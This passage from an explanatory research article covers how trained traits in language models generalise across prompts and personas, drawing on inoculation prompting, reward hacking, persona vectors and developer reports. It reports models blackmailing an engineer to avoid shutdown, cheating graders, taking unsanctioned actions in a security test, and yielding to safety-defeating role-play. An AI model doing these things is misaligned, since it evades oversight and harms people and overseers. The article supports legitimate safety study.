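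| Model and behaviour | Training prompt, without / with penalty | Other prompts, without / with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, goblins | 56.0% / 61.0% | 39.4% / 4.5% |
| Qwen, reward hacking | 69.0% / 74.2% | 69.5% / 10.7% |
| Llama, goblins | 60.1% / 64.0% | 50.5% / 6.1% |
| Llama, reward hacking | 87.9% / 86.7% | 87.1% / 24.5% |

The penalty confined both behaviours to the training prompt without weakening them there, though Llama still reward-hacked about a quarter of the time under other prompts. It also worked under prompts not used in the penalty, such as one for a noir detective, as one would expect if those characters draw on a shared default.

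In reinforcement learning, where a model tries out answers and training reinforces those that score well, the penalty instead stopped Qwen from learning to cheat the grader. Without the penalty, Qwen cheated in 42–55% of its solutions, depending on the test prompt. With it, the rate was at most 0.2% under every prompt, including the training prompt, and most of the gain in genuine solutions remained. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to find the exploit by chance, so training had little cheating to reinforce.

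Such a penalty would tend to confine a trait to the system prompt it was trained under. That would suit a company that sells a rude comic character and doesn't want its tutor to be rude too. An operator who wants customer-service warmth to carry over to every role should leave the penalty out.

### Naming the unwanted trait during training

Training examples often contain both a trait the operator wants and one it doesn't. Customer-service chats, for instance, may be both warm and sycophantic. In October 2025, two groups proposed a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the operator adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training examples, then removes the instruction when using the model.

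In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths problems in Spanish and entirely in capitals. Ordinarily, it learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. They argue that training changes a model's parameters to make the training answers more probable, so if the prompt already makes Spanish probable, there is less pressure to learn to speak Spanish in general.

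The effect of a training prompt depends on its meaning. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt saying the model's code often contains a subtle error limited emergent misalignment from insecure code, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention errors did not. They also taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and found that "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a prompt that mentioned Spanish. The effect was weaker in a parallel experiment in which "Alice" wrote in capitals. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a strongly worded prompt reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models, and prompts of this kind also did better than placebo prompts.

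Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested sycophancy in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a small model on conversations in which the user's sums were always right and the model praised them, which taught it to agree with wrong sums too. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training examples reduced this, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. They found that the more strongly an instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it usually worked.

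A model can agree with users less often without becoming more honest. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that on a rebuilt version of the arithmetic test, the method rarely led models to reject the user's false claim and give the right answer. An operator who used it on customer-service chats would need to check what the model does instead of flattering users.

### When any prompt will do

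Some of the benefit of inoculation prompting may come merely from training under one prompt and testing under another. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) repeated earlier inoculation experiments and added irrelevant training prompts, such as a fact about honey or the planet Venus. In several of their seven set-ups, these also made trained traits rarer under other prompts, because the model had partly learned to show the traits only when the training prompt was present. But irrelevant prompts made writing in Spanish and in capitals more common under other prompts, and each result comes from a single training run.

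Even switching between two bland system prompts could weaken a trained trait. Models trained on insecure code under Qwen's standard system prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen and a helpful assistant, were noticeably less misaligned when tested under "You are a helpful assistant" than models trained under that shorter prompt. Riché and Warncke still think that inoculation, when it works well, works mainly because the prompt names the trait. But an ordinary fixed prompt, whether or not it inoculates, can make a wanted trait such as warmth depend on that prompt.

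The suppressed trait can also come back under some system prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, using the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models almost never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the one used in training. They also did so at substantial rates under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", though the rates varied widely between training runs.

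The subject of a user's message can also determine whether a trained trait appears, even without a system prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. An operator who tests a model only with standard questions could miss a trait that appears when users raise the subjects the operator's product deals with.

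### Traits that follow a character

In *Story Imprinting*, a model mostly picked up the odd habits of helpful characters rather than dismissive ones. The paper also tested how a system prompt selects among traits the model has learned. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, on equal numbers of stories about each type of character, then repeated the experiment with the habits swapped in case one was easier to learn.

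With no system prompt, the model took up the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. When a system prompt made the model dismissive, the dismissive character's habit became the more common one. In another experiment, one character was sarcastic, ended replies in French and used lists. That character's habit mostly became more frequent as the system prompt gave the model more of these features. The model had learned both habits, and the persona assigned in the prompt largely determined which one appeared.

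A model can learn a trait from narration, even if no character expresses it in dialogue. In other stories, an adviser gave equally good help with spreadsheets and with emotional problems, but the narration described body language that suggested the adviser liked one and disliked the other. The model chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional one 66% of the time after training on stories in which the adviser seemed to like spreadsheets, and 16% of the time after training on the opposite stories. The preference also extended to logic puzzles, which did not appear in the stories.

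These results suggest that an operator can't judge a trained model by testing it only under its default persona. A prompt to play a sarcastic character might bring out habits that the model learned from sarcastic people in its training text and that never appear in ordinary tests.

### A shared persona or similar inputs

The correlation that Zhao and colleagues found could arise from similarity alone, without a persona. Li and colleagues used similarity to explain spread between subject areas. The distance between two prompts reflects every difference between them, including length, topic and language. Even the string of nonsense, which has no character, has a distance from the default. Zhao and colleagues did not check whether the similarity of the prompts' wording would have predicted narrowness equally well.

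Wording alone is probably not the answer. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen models on bad advice under "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and then tried 18 system prompts. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% with the training prompt. They compared two predictors of how strongly each prompt brought the behaviour back:

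| Trained behaviour and model | Correlation with internal similarity | Correlation with text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Writing in capitals, 7 billion parameters | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Writing in capitals, 14 billion parameters | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Capitals were hard to predict from text similarity, because "Do not write in uppercase" resembles the training prompt but means the opposite. Internal similarity also had an advantage, because Kwon and colleagues measured it in the trained model just before the reply, when the model's state may already reflect what it is about to write. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring distance before training. Internal similarity also predicted capitals at least as well as it predicted misalignment. Since capitals are a matter of formatting,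 this suggests that the measure isn't specific to character.

Similarity can't be the whole explanation either. It is the same in both directions, so on its own it should make a behaviour spread about as easily from the default to a character prompt as the other way around. When Zhao and colleagues trained the goblin behaviour with no system prompt, it appeared in 40.2% of replies under three character prompts. When they trained it under those three prompts, it appeared in only 0.4% of replies under other prompts. The corresponding rates for sycophancy were much closer, at 60.5% and 46.1%.

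A shared default persona would produce this lopsidedness, but it could also arise because a character prompt gives the model a distinctive cue to associate with the behaviour, which it lacks without a prompt. One of Zhao and colleagues' tests counts against that alternative. They trained Llama on risky financial advice under a meaningless session number, which is also a distinctive cue. Misalignment still spread almost everywhere, at 57.1% with the number and 48.8% without it. When the training prompt instead described an artificial creature made by alchemists, the figures were 67.0% with the prompt and 27.7% without it. The character prompt therefore confined the behaviour better than the arbitrary number did, though this comparison rests on a single character.

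*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) adds some support to the idea that training changes the default itself. The more training had shifted a model's internal state towards recklessness when no system prompt was present, the more the trained trait appeared in its ordinary replies. The rank correlations were between 0.49 and 0.94, but each is based on only six versions of the training.

However, a persona can't explain why rewording the prompt matters. When Riché and Warncke replaced a fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of paraphrases, the wanted trait became more common under other prompts in most of the set-ups with clear results, and often the unwanted one did too. The requested trait was the same in every paraphrase, so they should all have evoked much the same character as the fixed prompt. Part of what the model learned with the fixed prompt was evidently tied to its exact wording.

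A shared default probably exists in some form, but it works alongside ordinary learning from cues. To separate the two, researchers could train a model under one prompt and test it under another, using some pairs that describe the same character in very different words and others that differ by a few words but describe opposite characters. If the trained trait carries over only when the character stays the same, regardless of wording, that would strongly support the persona account. An operator who wants warmth to persist when the model's role changes could vary the wording of the customer-service prompt throughout training, but any sycophancy in the training chats would probably spread more easily too.

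## What developers have found in their own models

Outside researchers can't retrain ChatGPT or Claude, so most of the training experiments described so far used small open models. The companies that build commercial models can retrain them, read their training data and measure patterns in what the models write to millions of users. But companies choose which findings to publish, and when a trait spreads by accident in a released model, they usually don't have an otherwise identical model without the trait for comparison.

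### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an accident of this kind. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in late 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in odd metaphors. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI then noticed that it was concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional personality whose system prompt asked for a playful and wise mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

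The prompt was only part of the cause. OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning to teach the personality, rewarding responses that fitted it. The reward was meant to encourage playful language, but in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it tended to score responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other responses to the same task.

OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as training went on, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in responses written without the prompt. A habit can spread and still be concentrated in one personality. For example, if goblin mentions rose from 1 to 4 per 100 Nerdy responses and from 1 to 4 per 10,000 other responses, both rates would quadruple, but Nerdy's would still be 100 times higher. The narrowness measure from the previous section, which subtracts one rate from the other, would rise from 0.99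 to 3.96 percentage points, as if the habit had become more confined. An operator needs the proportional changes to see whether a habit is spreading, and the rates themselves to see whether users will notice it.

The habit could also spread through fine-tuning data, because developers often reuse a model's own responses as examples for later fine-tuning. The reward made playful responses more common, and some of these mentioned goblins. Some of those responses then became training examples, which made the model even more likely to mention goblins, and so on. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt.

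OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of goblins.

The evidence that Nerdy training caused the spread is good but circumstantial. OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward, which would be the decisive test. Users who choose a nerdy personality may also ask about fantasy games more often, which could account for some of the 66.7%. But users' choice of topics can't explain why the reward favoured creature words in responses to the same task. The work on the Persona Hierarchy Model also later reproduced the spread of goblin mentions from one system prompt to others in small models.

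It is much easier to count the word "goblin" in a million transcripts than to find misplaced warmth. An operator that reuses its best customer-service chats to train a tutor may pass on habits it has never thought to measure.

### Teaching Claude to explain itself

Anthropic has deliberately tried to make good behaviour spread across contexts. In tests built around fictional dilemmas, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this mainly to the models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations with a user in which the model had no tools. That training had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but in the tests the model worked as an agent, reading and sending emails on its own. The restraint learned in chat had not fully carried over to agent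 work.

The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests that gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, in which the model does nothing wrong | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics | about 3% |
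| A larger set of these, with 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma, with 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite | 19% |

In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks it through. In one, a security engineer at an electricity grid asks whether to let software take more drastic defensive action without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold and discusses how to keep people in control of the decision. Unlike the tests, the conversation involves no emails to send and no threat to the model. Training on the advice examples still worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that resembled the tests.

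Anthropic also runs automated audits, in which another model tries to provoke bad behaviour in a wide range of situations. Training on dilemmas like the tests did not improve results on these audits. The model trained on advice did best on the overall measure of misconduct. A comparison of two released models supports the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

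A model can do well on a test by learning to recognise the set-up, such as a threatened shutdown and an email that reveals a secret, and to decline whenever it appears. Learning this doesn't help the model in situations that look different. Kutasov and colleagues think that what a model learns from giving advice does carry over, because the model has to explain why one action is better than another, and those reasons apply in other situations.

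The last row of the table complicates this explanation. To make the advice examples, Claude wrote a response and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewrite, training on advice hardly helped, so discussing ethical dilemmas was not enough, and nearly all the improvement depended on the quality of the responses. The rewrite may have improved the reasons given for the advice, but it may also have changed the advice itself or its tone, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

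Other kinds of training carried over too. Anthropic trained models on invented documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AI systems behaving well. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. In another experiment, the researchers added unneeded tools and more varied system prompts to ordinary safety conversations. The model then improved faster on the agent tests, by a small but significant amount. An operator who wants a trait to hold in several products could try varying the tools and system prompts in the training examples, even when they have nothing to do with the trait.

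In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, although the rate was still high under the name Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that another name separates the model from the character that safety training shaped. Many operators rename the model they use, and the new name alone might weaken some trained behaviour. A shop that calls its assistant "Sunny" should therefore test the model under that name.

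All the tests in the table are about extreme misconduct, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. They also tried many variants of the training and highlight the ones that worked best in their report.

A later assessment from the same company is much less hopeful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, since Kutasov and colleagues show that some training carries over to very different situations, while Lindsey describes what often happens. Several of the variants in the table would fit Lindsey's description. Neither account gives the share of attempts that succeed. A company gains little by criticising its own training in public,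 which makes Lindsey's judgement more credible.

Newer models can still act in ways that conflict with their answers in conversation. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a security test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that ran the test, then recreated the situation in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* that the model often did things as an agent that it called harmful to real people when asked about them directly. They found similar results in models from other companies.

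### Training on documents about AI

OpenAI tested a method similar to Anthropic's documents and stories, with mostly negative results. The method, midtraining, adds a stage between pretraining and the later training that turns a model into an assistant. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. One version trained on 230,000 documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which fictional AI systems choose the right action. Another trained on the same number of documents in which they choose the wrong one, and the third skipped midtraining. All three then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

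OpenAI tested the finished models in situations that were less and less like the documents:

| Tests | Effect of the documents |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about fictional AI systems | Good examples gave the best scores and bad examples the worst |
| Chat | Good and bad examples mostly gave similar scores, equal to or better than no documents |
| Work as an agent | No significant difference on average |

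The documents changed the answers the model picked in a quiz but had no consistent effect on its work as an agent. An operator who tested such a model only by asking what an AI should do would have expected a difference in use that mostly did not appear.

Surprisingly, documents about badly behaved AI systems improved some chat scores. OpenAI hypothesises that any text on the subject may make good and bad conduct more salient to the model, so that it learns good behaviour faster in later training.

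OpenAI's result appears to contradict Anthropic's. The amount of text doesn't explain the difference, since both companies used at least 300 million tokens, but the choice of test may explain part of it. Anthropic's main measure for its documents was the blackmail rate. Blackmail was one of the few tests on which OpenAI's good examples also beat both the bad examples and no documents, so OpenAI would have reported a success if it had run only that test.

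The companies' documents also differed. OpenAI used stories about assorted fictional systems, while many of Anthropic's documents described one character in detail. And documents may mainly affect how a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which description of intended behaviour their earlier training documents discussed. OpenAI's models had no later safety training for the documents to influence.

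In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether documents can control what a model learns later. They used Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, so this isn't a developer's report on its own product. Learning to cheat on coding tasks can cause emergent misalignment, and inoculation prompting, here an instruction that presents cheating as acceptable, can prevent it. To test whether a model could learn beforehand from documents that cheating is acceptable, Jose and Stastny wrote roughly 56,000 documents that presented it as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests.

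The documents worked by every direct measure. The model described cheating favourably, defended that view in debates and approved of its own cheating. The researchers then trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests that it could pass by cheating. If the model had really come to treat cheating as innocent, learning to cheat should not have affected the rest of its behaviour.

The model trained on the documents misbehaved more than a model that had never seen them. Misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in the four training runs with documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in the five without. Inoculation prompting, by contrast, kept misconduct close to the level of models that never learned to cheat. The documents had raised misconduct on one of the tests even before the model learned to cheat, but leaving that test out did not change the conclusion.

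The same method did work for a new association. When documents linked cheating to particular ethical positions, models that later learned to cheat also adopted those positions. Jose and Stastny infer that documents can add a link between two traits more easily than they can break one learned in pretraining. In both experiments the model appeared to hold the intended belief, so its answers could not be used to predict which experiment would fail. This is a further reason not to treat a model's description of its own values as a measure of its character. A model that argues well for honesty may still behave dishonestly after an operator fine-tunes it for a new job.

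### Good behaviour trained only on health

The clearest evidence that a good trait can spread between subjects comes from OpenAI. For *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote realistic conversations to test 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks. In one conversation, a user asks about a study of turmeric for Crohn's disease that the model seems to have invented earlier. A good response retracts the claim and describes what evidence there is.

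The researchers replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with such conversations from many subject areas and rewarded responses that showed the trait. They compared this model with one trained on the same amount of ordinary data alone. The model trained with the conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests of honesty, cheating, health advice and other matters, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It was significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three.

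They then repeated the experiment using only conversations about health. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, 14 of them significantly, and gained an average of 11.3 points across all 19. On impossible coding tasks, where a model can pass only by cheating, its score for honest conduct rose from 0.14 to 0.40. In the reverse experiment, training without health or science conversations still improved the model's health advice.

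In another control, Jagadeesh and colleagues used the original mixed conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. None of the ten representative tests improved significantly, compared with seven when the traits were rewarded. The subject of the conversations was therefore not enough to produce the improvement, much as dilemmas without well-written responses were not enough for Claude.

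This is close to the operator's situation, since it involves desirable traits, with training in one subject area and testing in others. It is also more encouraging than Lindsey's verdict. But the comparison model scored only 0.14 for honesty on the coding tasks, so it had a lot of room to improve, and the same training might add less to a finished commercial model. Outsiders also can't repeat many of the tests, because they are internal to OpenAI. Warmth wasn't among the main traits, and it might spread less widely than honesty about uncertainty, which is useful in nearly any task, because warmth suits some tasks much better than others.

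The training also made good behaviour less dependent on the system prompt. When the system prompt asked for bad medical guidance, the comparison model's average score on health and mental-health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt asking for careful guidance improved both models by about the same amount, so the trained model had not simply become worse at following prompts.

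The study also gives a rare figure for how consistent the differences between commercial models are across tests. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment tests. The average rank correlation between two tests was 0.107, which is more than chance would produce but very weak. At that level, the better of two models on one test would also be better on another only 53 or 54% of the time.

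The correlation may be low because released models differ in hundreds of respects, which may push different behaviours in different directions. The health training improved 17 of 19 other tests, but that experiment compared two models that differed in only one respect, which happened to affect many behaviours in the same direction. The tests also cover traits as different as flattery and factual accuracy, so the low correlation doesn't show that any single trait is inconsistent. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that the model with the best score for factual accuracy will also flatter users the least.

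### What models do with real users

Developers can also observe a model's character in everyday use. In an early attempt, *Values in the Wild* (2025), Anthropic had a language model read several hundred thousand anonymised conversations with Claude and list the values that Claude's replies expressed. Some values, such as helpfulness and transparency, were common across many kinds of task. Others depended on the subject. Claude emphasised healthy boundaries unusually often when people asked about relationships, and historical accuracy when they asked about disputed historical events.

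These could be if-then patterns in Claude's character, or merely trait activation, since a question about a refund gives Claude no occasion to mention boundaries. The study also covered only Claude, so it can't show whether another model would emphasise different things on the same tasks.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) later sorted 266 values from the list into a new classification. They also trained four open models on individual values from Anthropic's constitution and measured how each model's adherence to the other values changed. The similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (the correlation was 0.05). An operator who trains a model to be "compassionate" therefore can't tell from the descriptions whether the model will also become more "patient".

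The biggest problem with records of real use is that different people bring different tasks. Suppose that a model replies warmly to 90% of polite messages and 50% of rude ones, whatever the subject, and that customers with a complaint are rude more often than patients. These numbers are invented:

| | Polite messages | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 80% | 82% |
| Customer service | 40% | 66% |

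The logs would show a difference of 16 points between the two contexts, even though the model treats polite patients and polite customers the same way. Differences between users can also hide a real difference between contexts. The operator could compare polite messages only with polite messages, but users also differ in age, language, mood and many other ways that the logs may not record.

One solution is to give different models the same real conversation, as a deception test in OpenAI's midtraining study does. OpenAI takes anonymised ChatGPT conversations, removes the final reply and has each model write a new one. It picks conversations that tend to produce deception, so the results can't show how common deception is in ordinary use, but they allow a fair comparison between models.

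Researchers can also write the queries themselves. In 2025, Anthropic and its collaborators generated over 300,000 queries that force a choice between two values, and gave them to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Each model had a distinct pattern of priorities, so models differ even when the questions are the same, which records of one product can't show. The results don't show whether a model that puts kindness above frankness in these queries would also do so as a tutor.

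A model can perform well on average over a large set of queries and still fail badly on certain requests. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, describes a way to find such failures before release. The method searches for categories of request, described in ordinary language, that reliably make a model depart from its intended character. One invented example is "requests for feedback on a speech for a relative's funeral", where a normally frank model might praise any speech. Such a category is more useful than a single bad reply because it gives the "if" in an if-then pattern, and operators can check whether their users make such requests. But because the method looks for weak points, the failures it finds can't show how a model behaves on average.

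An operator with two products could borrow from both approaches by collecting real messages that make sense in either product, such as "I've been waiting for two hours and nobody has helped me". The model would then answer each message many times under the customer-service prompt and the medical prompt. Since the messages are the same, any consistent difference in warmth must come from the prompts.

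## What models' internal activity shows about traits and situations

A model that is equally warm to customers and patients may have one internal representation of warmth that influences its replies in both jobs, or it may have learned two separate habits that produce similar replies. The difference matters to an operator who wants to change the model. If the representation is shared, training the model to be colder to customers should also make it colder to patients, whereas separate habits could change independently. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from transcripts alone, so they record the activity inside open models.

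### Finding a trait's direction

For every token, each layer of a model produces a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with that many dimensions and look for a direction that corresponds to a trait.

To find a direction for warmth, they ask the model the same questions under an instruction to be warm and an instruction to be cold. A second model scores the replies, and the researchers discard any that don't follow the instruction. They average the activity over the warm replies and subtract the average over the cold ones:

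$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{warm}} - \bar{h}_{\text{cold}}$$

Both sets answer the same questions, so the subtraction removes most of what the activity owes to the questions. The researchers can then read how warm a new reply is from its position along $v$, which is $h \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert$. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of $v$ to its activity as it writes:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

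If replies get warmer as $\alpha$ rises, the direction influences behaviour rather than just correlating with it. If $\alpha$ is too large, the model writes nonsense.

Suppose that activity consists of only two numbers, which average (5, 2) for warm replies and (1, −1) for cold ones in this invented example. The direction from cold to warm is then (4, 3). Warm replies average 5.2 along it and cold ones 0.2. A new reply with activity (3, 1) scores 3.0, about halfway between them. Adding half of the direction to that activity gives (5, 2.5), which scores 5.5, slightly above the average for warm replies.

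Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues named these directions persona vectors in *Persona Vectors* (2025), which dealt mainly with evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), Chen's team showed that the vectors can be used to detect when fine-tuning has changed a model's character, and proposed steering during training to prevent such changes. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's trait directions differ mainly along two axes, which match warmth and competence, traits that are also prominent in people's impressions of each other.

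### One trait in different kinds of text

If a model had a separate version of a trait for each setting, a vector from one setting should work better there than vectors from other settings. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, tested this for evil in OLMo-3-7B before any assistant training. They extracted one vector from descriptions of what a character would do, one from dialogue and one from narration, then used each on all three kinds of text. The table shows how much each vector raised the evil score, which started between 1 and 2 on a 100-point scale.

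| Vector taken from | Descriptions | Dialogue | Narration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogue | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Narration | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |

The matching vector was the strongest of the three only on descriptions. On dialogue, the vector from narration had a larger effect than the one from dialogue, and on narration, the vector from descriptions had the largest effect. The kind of text the model was writing accounts for about 93% of the variation among the nine figures, and the source of the vector for about 3%. A shared trait would produce this pattern if some settings let it show more than others. But the experiment covers only one trait, and the three settings are all ways of telling a story, which differ less than an operator's products do.

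Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that vectors extracted after only 0.22% of pretraining still steered the finished assistant. This supports Marks and colleagues' view that assistant training draws on characters the model has already learned.

Results are less encouraging when the task changes. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) used Chen's method to make vectors for 36 writing styles from replies to general questions. They then steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as the models wrote summaries and emails. Many vectors lost much of their effect, especially in summaries, though the one for writing like a tweet became stronger. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that a vector may include parts of a style specific to the task it came from. However, they scored the two settings with different judges and scales, which may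 account for some of the change. A summary of a news report also leaves little room for some styles, such as addressing the reader as "you".

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues applied the same method to the default persona as a whole. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including reviewer and ghost, and collected 1,200 replies for each role. They discarded out-of-character replies, averaged the internal activity for each role, and looked for the direction along which the roles differed most.

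In all three models, this direction had fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and professionals such as consultants and reviewers at the other. The roles' positions along it correlated at over 0.92 between any two models. The default persona was almost at the professional end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activity of the default persona minus the average over the roles.

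To see which conversations move a model along this axis, they had three other models play users in four kinds of conversation. Each kind had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns, without a system prompt. During help with coding or writing, the tested models stayed close to the default persona. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they moved far from it. All three models showed this difference, whichever model played the user. Lu and colleagues also grouped the individual messages by their effect:

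| Messages that kept the model near its default | Messages that moved it away |
|---|---|
| Requests for a limited task, such as a checklist | Pressure to reflect on its own nature |
| Technical questions | Demands to describe what it experiences |
| Requests to edit or refine a text | Requests to write in a particular voice |
| Practical how-to questions | Disclosures of emotional distress |

Much of what Lu and colleagues call "persona drift" may be a response to the latest message rather than a gradual slide. The content of that message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in the model's position in its next reply, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues infer that the position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before. The 10% figure is weak support for this, because successive messages in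 a conversation are usually alike, so the model moves little between them and noise makes up much of the change. A better test would put the same message at the end of very different conversations.

In one case study, Qwen was told to play a broker who deals in inside information. It moved far from its default and gave unethical advice. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, it returned to its usual range and refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. A model's position on the axis thus seems to follow an if-then pattern, in which practical questions move it back towards the default.

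When Lu and colleagues assigned a role and then made a harmful request, models that had moved further from the default along the axis complied more often. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounts for 15 to 27% of the variation in compliance. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the default, but the demon is more harmful. An operator of a companion app could use the axis to notice that a model has moved away from its usual character, but not to tell whether it has become kinder or crueller.

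A reply about grief might also score far from the default simply because it uses emotional language, as bards and ghosts often do. The best evidence against this explanation is an experiment with activation capping, in which Lu and colleagues raised a model's activity on the axis to a typical value whenever it fell below that value. In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful replies to role-play prompts designed to defeat safety training by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. In one conversation, Llama encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts without capping, but recognised them as signs of serious distress with it. Activity on the axis therefore affects behaviour in some very different conversations, although the researchers selected the case studies, the users were simulated, and none of the three models was a frontier model.

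### Opposite reactions to the same situation

In the conversations Lu and colleagues studied, the subject changed along with the persona. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, kept the situation fixed. For each Big Five trait, they wrote 500 pairs of sentences. Each pair describes one situation and two reactions to it, one typical of a high level of the trait and one typical of a low level. They ran the sentences through DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and broke down the model's activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

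They kept a feature if it was active in at least 80 more of the 500 sentences on one side than on the other, and in at least a fifth of the sentences on one side. They then strengthened and weakened each remaining feature while the model answered open questions. A feature qualified if the answers shifted steadily from one end of the trait to the other on at least one question, which is a lenient standard.

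Zhang, Wang and Su reworded all the sentences to check that the chosen features didn't just respond to particular words. They then steered the model on TRAIT, the benchmark of everyday situations, where it had to advise a user by choosing between options. In the table, the gap is the difference between the number of high-trait and low-trait sentences that activated the feature. The last three columns show how often the model chose a high-trait option.

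| Trait | Gap, original wording | Gap, reworded | Feature weakened | No steering | Feature strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
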